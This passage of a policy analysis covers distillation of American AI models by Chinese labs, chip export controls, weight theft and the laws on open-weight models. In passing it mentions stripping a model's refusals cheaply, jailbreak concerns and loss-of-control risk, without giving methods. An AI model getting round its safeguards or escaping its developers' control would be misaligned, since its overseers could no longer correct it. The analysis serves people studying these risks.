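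Anthropic's September report fits this narrower version better than the White House's. It says Moonshot targeted Claude Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some for training. The government has stood by its claim about Fable. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Moonshot in an advisory of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

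Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, also found that Moonshot AI's K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. That suggests its training data included Claude's answers. It doesn't show which Claude model wrote them or how they got there, since people post conversations with Claude all over the internet.

### How much does distillation explain?

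The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model gained from them. If the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 115 billion tokens, or about 0.6 per cent of a 20-trillion-token training set, so Claude's answers could not have supplied most of K3's general knowledge. But a small amount of well-chosen text can change a model a great deal, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did. The campaigns also concentrated on programming and tool use, the skills that made K3 competitive. The cleanest test would be to retrain K3 without the disputed answers, which only Moonshot could do.

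Official and independent judgements differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. The September advisory claims that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that public information didn't show how much distillation contributed, and that it was unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. She pointed to Chinese engineers' inventiveness and to other ways of acquiring American technology. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figures. Toner's position is better supported, because the advisory's count of models and requests, as CyberScoop reports it, shows a large effort but not what it achieved.

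Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, made the more limited claim that distillation partly evades the chip controls and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. A White House memo from April similarly said that distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

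Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because people who don't know about it take China's progress as proof that the controls have failed, and because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The first reason depends on how much distillation contributed to that progress, which is disputed. The second is weaker than it sounds, since training a model like K3 on 115 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 600 H100s could do in less than four days. A company that used the answers to set up reinforcement learning would need considerably more chips, but far fewer than a frontier training run requires.

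Closed developers can make distillation harder. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the reasoning itself. Anthropic also bans accounts it identifies as distilling, but resellers then open new ones. Toner warns that stricter checks would also block some legitimate customers. Kratsios argued in April that developers who depend on distillation will have a weak foundation as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lawfare's writers doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the publication's technology editor argues that nobody can stop software at a border, so countries should strengthen their defences instead.

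### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, even for a developer that copies nobody. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the fall in cost into two parts. Better hardware provides more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each calculation. In their notation:

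performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time. Chip controls worsen f_h for Chinese developers, who get fewer calculations per dollar because they have to pay more for compute or use slower chips. The controls don't affect f_a, because algorithms spread through research papers, published models and people who change jobs.

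The combined gains have made training much cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

Pilz and colleagues show that efficiency gains have two effects at once. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, because reaching it takes less money. The performance effect lets the biggest spenders move ahead too, because the same amount of money buys a better model. A capability that only one company had can therefore spread to many others while that company develops the next one.

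This simple version assumes that everyone gets the same improvements. In practice the leaders widen their lead by keeping some methods to themselves and raising their spending faster than others. A ceiling on useful performance can narrow that lead. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer gain much by spending more on them. Some kinds of misuse, such as attacks on weakly defended companies, may have a similar ceiling.

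Estimates of how fast algorithms improve are uncertain. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. None of these figures is recent, and Epoch's doesn't cover improvements in the later stages of training, which have produced much of the progress in programming and hacking.

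With a threefold yearly gain, a developer needs a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two. For the earlier example of a run that takes 145,000 H100s for 100 days, the different estimates give:

| Yearly gain | H100s needed after one year | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 80,000 | 44,000 |
| 3-fold | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| 4-fold | 36,000 | 9,100 |
| 5.3-fold | 27,000 | 5,200 |

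If training efficiency tripled each year, a developer that still had all 145,000 chips after two years could train a model that would have required 1.3 million at the start.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights has a private copy beyond the developer's control, as everyone would if the weights had been published. Toner points out that the thief also doesn't need the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief needs only enough chips to run the model, and can distil it freely.

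A stolen model benefits fewer people than a published one. Researchers and defenders get nothing from it, and a government that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret, so its targets may not know it has the model. Few criminals would benefit either, unless someone posted the model online, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

The size of a model's weights gives its developer some protection against theft. Toner puts the weights of today's leading models at several terabytes and considers stealing them difficult but possible. Copying 1.4 terabytes would take about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second, but over four months if the developer limited the connection to one megabit per second. Anthropic introduced such bandwidth limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as part of protections meant to stop criminals and most other thieves. It did not claim that they would stop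 a state that had singled out the company.

Security at the leading developers probably still falls short of that. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, found many areas where the companies could improve immediately, and others where resisting more sophisticated attackers would take large investments over a longer period. The companies have had two years to act on the report, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they have done, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers.

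The thefts Toner lists were of material other than model weights. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its models. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

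Stolen methods could matter as much as stolen weights. A stolen model gradually falls behind newer ones, but a better training method makes every later run cheaper. Methods are also much easier to steal. Toner notes that a valuable method may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often take such knowledge with them when they change employers. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, this is how a leader's private improvements to f_a reach everyone else.

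### Why chip controls delay followers less than leaders

The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of how long a shortage of compute should hold a developer back. If two developers have equally good methods and one has several times as much compute, the other reaches the same level after:

delay in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The Institute for Progress put the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1. That advantage would mean a delay of 2.5 years with a threefold yearly gain, and about 20 months even with the fastest estimate, a 5.3-fold gain. Yet the institute estimated that China lagged by only about six and a half months.

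Chinese developers are therefore catching up much faster than this calculation implies. Distillation may explain part of the difference, but other factors may too. Several rival companies split America's compute, and each divides its share among many experiments and customers. A follower can put a larger share of its compute into one good model, and it knows which approaches have already worked. The calculation can't separate these causes. It also compares whole countries, though no single developer has all of a country's chips.

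Chip controls can work for longer against a country that wants to lead than against a developer that only wants to reach last year's level. Better algorithms help both sides, so a country with 16 times as much compute as its rival can stay ahead for as long as it keeps that ratio. But the compute needed for any particular capability keeps falling, and a developer that lacks enough this year will have enough later. At a threefold yearly gain, the 145,000-chip run would fit on 760 H100s in just under five years. That is roughly the most that BIS lets a foreign data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Distillation can shorten the wait, and stealing the weights would end it immediately.

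## What can the law do about published weights?

Chip controls can delay a developer that wants to match last year's frontier, but they don't affect what it does with the finished model. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model's weights off the internet needs other laws. It can require tests before release, demand an export licence, or penalise people who use the model afterwards. These laws work best on companies with offices, customers and lawyers within the government's reach, and much less well on foreign developers or on criminals who already have a copy.

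### Duties before release

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, compare the rules in the United States, the European Union and China, and find that China enforces the most. These are the main rules on what a developer must do before it releases a capable model:

| Rules | In force from | What the developer does | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
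| US federal testing framework | August 2026, voluntary | Gives the government up to 30 days' access before release | Exempt for now |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publishes a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model | No exemption |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Writes a safety plan and reports incidents | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assesses risks, tests the model against attack, reports incidents | No exemption |
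| China's generative AI measures | 2023 | Passes a security assessment and registers the model before offering a public service | Apply to services in China, not to files |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a testing requirement for open weights. Its open-source exemption covers models that anyone may use, change and share, and whose weights and design are public. Their developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. But the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. On the earlier estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Kimi K3.1 Pro is just above that threshold, so Moonshot would have to test it and reduce its risks whether or not it published the weights.

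The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who put a model on the European market, including as a free download. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall would end a hosted service, but for published weights it would only remove the official download page. The fines matter more to Amazon or Alibaba, which sell cloud services in Europe, than to a start-up with no European assets.

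Most people who alter a model have no duties under this part of the Act. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as its new developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, which buys far less compute than that. Anyone could put such a copy online without having to test it first.

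The American state laws cover fewer models. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is over eight times the estimate for K3.1 Pro. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, but the company still decides whether its model is safe enough to release. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in May 2026.

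Under these rules, therefore, no official in Washington, Sacramento or Brussels can refuse permission for a release in advance. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei endorsed such a power in a June 2026 essay, where he supported binding tests like those the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines and government authority to block an unsafe model.

### The American testing framework

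President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary programme for testing the most capable models before release. The White House explained the details to AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August and has no plans to publish them. Officials told the companies that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

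Other reports describe a wider exemption. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that it also covers American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that companies and officials may disagree about which models those are. Sources quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) confirmed that the framework leaves out open models but said the administration might add them later. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check them against the framework's text. But the accounts are compatible, and the framework appears to exempt all open-weight models for now, including Chinese ones.

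It makes sense to leave Chinese developers out of a voluntary programme, since Moonshot could have declined to join. American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, but *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that "China doesn't care about that".

The exemption for American open-weight developers is harder to justify. Amazon can't correct a missed danger in copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded, so a test before release is more useful for Ergo than for Claude. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues against exempting them from rules on reducing risk. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules which penalise open weights would favour closed systems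 and let other countries take the lead in open models.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A test that applies equally to open and closed models doesn't single out open weights, although it may cost more for a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing from it. The positions do conflict over what happens when a model fails the test. A closed developer can add safeguards and then release the model, but an open-weight developer may have no lasting fix, so an equal test could still keep more open models off the market.

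The administration objects to regulation in general. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. AI models change faster than most regulations, but a law could require a test without specifying its contents. The order already relies on government testers who update their methods from one model to the next.

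Government testers also examine open-weight models outside the framework, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. They can warn defenders about what they find, but CAISI could not have delayed either release because it has no authority over Chinese companies.

### Why export law usually leaves published weights alone

American export law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, or to share the knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule extended this requirement to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, under a new category called 4E091. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public, which left most open-source AI development outside the controls. Companies never had to comply even for closed weights,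 because the Trump administration dropped the rule before the deadline.

The exclusion follows a general principle in the US export regulations, which don't apply to most technology and software available to the public without limits on passing it on. A licence requirement is meant to keep something from particular foreigners, and it can't do that if they can download it from a website.

The First Amendment may also limit what the law can do about published weights. A rule that requires the government's permission to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court panel sided with him in 1999 and treated the program's source code as speech. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed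 its encryption rules before the rehearing. Nobody knows how a court would treat model weights. The argument for protecting them looks weaker than Bernstein's, because people don't read weights to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code.

The government can make exceptions to the principle. In 2020 the Commerce Department restored export controls on files that machines can use to make gun parts, even when somebody has posted the files online. It could try something similar for the weights of models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities.

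Such a rule would bind Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. It would not normally bind Moonshot or Zhipu, because American export law doesn't usually cover models that Chinese companies develop in China and publish themselves. Just Security adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The top open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, is also already Chinese. Attackers might well choose it even without an export rule, and they would switch to it if a rule removed American models from the internet.

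### What happened when Washington controlled a model

The government has used export law against closed models. On 12 June 2026 BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that this included foreigners inside the United States. BIS was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

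The directive's legal basis was disputable. BIS had advised cloud companies since 2009 that they don't export anything when foreign customers merely use computing capacity on their servers. But the directive treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, although no user received the weights.

The next day Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana also advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser think none of this was a coincidence. Zhipu could have timed and advertised the release in response to the directive, but it must have trained the model well before 12 June.

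The Commerce Department had reversed the ban on Fable by early July. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the ban had already shown foreign governments and companies that Washington could take American AI away overnight, and had pushed them towards Chinese open-weight models. They report that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. That growth can't be evidence of the ban's effect, because most of it probably came before June and the Chinese models were also much cheaper. The ban's effect on foreign governments would take longer to appear, since they may sign multi-year contracts.

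The episode does show that a government has much more control over a hosted model than over one with published weights. One letter to one company ended access for customers worldwide. A similar letter to Zhipu a week later, even from Beijing, would not have affected the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

Khawam concluded in September that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The cases above suggest that a chokepoint is effective only if a company still has something it can withhold. A licence requirement can keep closed weights on a developer's servers, end foreign access to a hosted service, or stop a shipment of chips. Once a model's weights are on thousands of machines, the requirement affects only people who would have applied for a licence.

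### Sanctions and bans after release

The release of Kimi K3 in July prompted proposals to act against Chinese models that were already public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation and warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the warning as a complaint about trade. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. According to Axios, the administration had considered in 2025 letting American companies host these models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

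The Commerce Department also considered using its Entity List, which makes American suppliers get a licence before they sell to a company on it. The list doesn't stop Americans from taking something a listed company gives away. Commerce added Zhipu in January 2025, and the company published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 anyway. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology for its next model, but anyone could still download K3.

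Treasury sanctions would go further, because they forbid Americans to deal with a company at all. Platforms such as Hugging Face and most cloud providers would probably remove a sanctioned company's models rather than risk a fine. But the main sanctions statute doesn't let the president block trade in publications and other informational materials, and judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. No court has decided whether the limit also protects model weights.

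A ban can end the use of foreign software if the users depend on the supplier. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and from updating the copies they already had. Antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, so even customers who ignored the ban lost most of the software's value. Kimi K3, by contrast, will work as well in five years as it does today without any contact with Moonshot.

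The obvious objection to a ban on use is that criminals would not comply. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's network already faces prison, and an added penalty for using an illegal model would hardly deter them. They could also get the weights from a foreign website or another criminal. The users who would comply include defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered in July.

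Restrictions on hosting would hinder attackers with few skills or little money, much as deleting the file from the main download sites would. The largest models need expensive servers, so if American cloud companies could not offer K3, these attackers would lose the cheapest way to use it. The restrictions wouldn't stop someone who used a host in another country, or who rented a bare server and loaded the model privately, since the cloud company may not know what its customer is running.

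A ban makes more sense as a way to keep American business from depending on Chinese suppliers. Large companies obey the law and say publicly what they use. Airbnb runs a customer service agent on Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. A rule could change these companies' choices within months. But their compliance would do nothing about hacking or biological weapons, which supporters of a ban often list alongside dependence and censorship.

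So far the US government has done much less than it threatened. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to a 27 October notice described in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). In November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. NDTV describes the rule as an attempt to shame companies without angering industry or Beijing, and adds that a US government website had been using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

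A separate bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from using distillation to extract key features of closed American models. It targets how developers make models rather than who uses them afterwards.

### Will Beijing restrict releases?

Only China's government can reliably order Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba not to publish a model. Webster (2026) says in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it could do so through the law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, since they allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

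Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's announcement. Many people took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi presented four views on AI, with openness first and "security and controllability" second, and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The Wire China (2026) similarly suggests that open weights have suited Beijing until now but that limits may now be necessary.

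China has gained a lot from open release. Products around the world now use Chinese models, and the developers of those models have attracted investors and talent. Publishing the weights also lets companies with too few chips reach users they could not serve on their own machines. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on American companies' prices, which the Chinese government may welcome after four years of chip controls.

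Some observers expect the Chinese government to act once dissidents can use open models to organise against the Communist Party. Webster doubts it. People in China have to identify themselves to get online and to use the large platforms, and the models have some political censorship trained into their weights. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. A dissident who overcame these obstacles would still have to reach the public through networks that the state watches closely.

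Webster thinks hacking is a more likely reason. An attacker can use a Chinese model against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones, and the existing rules would not help, since they apply to AI services that companies offer to the public in China. He was writing in mid-August, when tests still put Chinese models well behind the American frontier in hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has since come much closer, so weak hacking ability is now a less convincing explanation for Beijing's tolerance.

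In August, Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which showed that a Chinese developer can slow down a release. The delay gave its security partners a short time to look for flaws, but two weeks is little time to repair old systems. Beijing could go further without ending open release altogether by making such delays compulsory, and longer for models that do well on hacking tests.

### Bills and talks in December 2026

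The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the bill in Congress that deals most directly with open models, would promote American ones. Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it five days later and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

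The bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those obstacles. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries for data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then publish a comparison with American models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. The complaint has some merit, because a model's ability to help with a biological weapon doesn't depend on where its developer is based, and Evans' office describes no similar risk assessment for American models. The office also describes no provision that would stop anyone from publishing or downloading a model.

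The FRONTIER Act would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). These duties depend on what a model can do, so they would presumably also apply to an American company that published a sufficiently capable model. A reviewer could then examine the model before its release, but the bill's effect on open weights would depend on whether a bad review could stop that release.

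The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without him, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would override only state laws on frontier safety that are less strict than the bill, whereas the original would have replaced them all.

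None of these bills could require Moonshot or Zhipu to test a model before publishing it, but an agreement between the United States and China could, because nearly all the leading open-weight developers are American or Chinese. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. On 10 November, a week before the two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

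Bessent was describing an exchange of methods, which would leave developers in both countries free to publish whatever they liked. Agreed methods would still be useful if either government later required tests, since the two sides would otherwise argue over whether a model had passed. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to keep the American lead. He and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

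## Which control reaches which threat?

Limits on chips can stop governments that want to build the world's strongest model, since that takes an enormous number of chips. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a finished model and something to run it on, so stopping him depends on limiting release. Dario Amodei prioritizes limits on chips largely because he fears such governments more than such criminals.

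### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

In July, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter. He described two threats, and the one that worries him most is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable such government, but not the only one. For this threat, he wrote, "it is irrelevant whether these models are released with open weights". The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry.

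His lesser worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He accepts that open-weight models may carry more of these risks than closed ones, whichever country they come from.

He proposed three measures:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and workarounds. Amodei calls this the most direct way to stop a rival state from getting ahead. He adds that it reduces misuse indirectly, by hampering the training of models that American law can't reach.
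2. The government should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

He rejected a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models because it would help with neither threat. The Chinese army doesn't need American customers, and "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

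Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because it has the same interest in preventing them.

### Has his position been consistent?

Amodei wrote that he had held these concerns for many years and that he and Anthropic had consistently advocated all three measures. His earlier writing supports these claims for the threats and chip controls, but less strongly for testing.

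Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, gives the same ranking. He was worried about individuals and small groups using AI to cause mass destruction, but was "likely substantially more" worried about powerful organisations using it to seize or extend power. He thought perhaps the most important single measure available was refusing to sell chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. This was because he believed China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expected AI that surpasses Nobel prizewinners in most fields to arrive within those years.

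Amodei's January essay also explains his fear of misuse. Few people who could make a biological weapon want to, because someone with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose. People angry enough to attempt mass murder usually lack the skill. A capable model could give them that skill by guiding them through weeks or months of work and helping when something went wrong. Amodei reported that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, found no clear benefit for novices. Amodei admitted that attackers might not have the patience for months of work, or might fear infecting themselves, but he thought it unwise to rely on that.

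The January essay listed three defences against biological attacks: safeguards that companies apply to their own models, government action, and better protection against disease. The safeguards included classifiers, which accounted for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some Claude models. But these safeguards mainly protect hosted models. According to *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, many open-weight developers build in few safeguards.

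Amodei's support for mandatory testing has been less steady. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, he recommended testing and auditing powerful new models. He also warned that once a developer releases a model in an uncontrolled way, "it's entirely out of your hands", according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. By 2025, Anthropic was campaigning for transparency laws instead, and in January 2026 Amodei still wanted to start with such laws and add stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

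He changed his mind in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had proved the danger of AI hacking, and that it was time for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He said a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. That explanation is reasonable, but it means Anthropic did not consistently advocate mandatory testing.

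In the June essay, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. For an open-weight model, only the power to block would matter. So although he opposes banning open-weight models as a category, he supports a power that could prohibit particular ones. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The real AI doomsday scenario?* claims that he would send open-source models to "software jail". That is wrong about most models, which he would exempt, but could turn out to be roughly right about the most capable ones.

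### Comparing the controls

The table below rates four controls against five threats, using the evidence on chips, safeguards, distillation and the law. "Limits on release" means rules or company decisions that keep a dangerous model's weights private.

| Threat | Chip controls | Limits on release | Testing before release | Action against distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Mostly. Building the strongest model takes a very large number of chips | Partly. It can't download American weights, but it can use its own models in secret | No. It would not submit a secret military model | Partly. It loses a shortcut but keeps its own engineers and chips |
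| State-backed hackers | Hardly. Their government can spare a few servers | Partly. They can't download a dangerous model but may have one from their government | Partly. Defenders get a warning | Indirectly. The models they use may improve more slowly |
| Criminal group | Hardly. It can buy or rent the few chips it needs | Mostly, if developers in every country comply | Mostly, if models that fail stay private | Indirectly, for the same reason |
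| Lone actor | Hardly. Smaller models run on affordable hardware | Mostly. A lone actor has few other ways to get an unmonitored model | Mostly, if models that fail stay private | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| Loss of control over AI | Partly. Chinese developers slow down, but American ones don't | Partly. The developer can still withdraw the model, but an accident can happen before release | Partly. Tests can miss a fault, or come too late | Hardly. The leading developers don't depend on it |

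State-backed hackers are the hardest to stop. They need few chips, and unlike most criminals they may be able to get a private model from their own government or steal one. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* raises the question of what governments, with their hacking expertise and computing power, could do with open models only a year behind the frontier. Keeping the newest weights private would not remove the older models these hackers already have.

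Testing helps against criminals and lone actors only if someone can act on a bad result. The government testers who examined Kimi K3 had no power to delay its release.

### Why chip controls miss most attackers

The example frontier training run needed about 145,000 H100s, while the finished Kimi K3 fits on 19. Training at the frontier can therefore take more than 7,000 times as many chips as running a published model. The ratio is smaller for today's open-weight models. A rough estimate suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 3,600 H100s, which would be nearly 200 times as many as K3 needs to run.

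Attackers can also choose a smaller model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, which Anthropic's researchers used to build a working exploit, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits each, the weights take up 160 gigabytes. jyn's post about the model, *a year to fix security*, puts the cost of hardware to run it at roughly $5,000 to $15,000. A lone actor could afford that, but not the hardware for the largest models.

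No export rule could realistically keep a few chips from people like this. American controls mainly restrict sales to China, and in much of the world a criminal can buy or rent suitable hardware legally. Saxe expected compressed and trimmed versions of GLM-5.2 to need even less hardware. A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, though this doesn't show that they went on to attack anyone.

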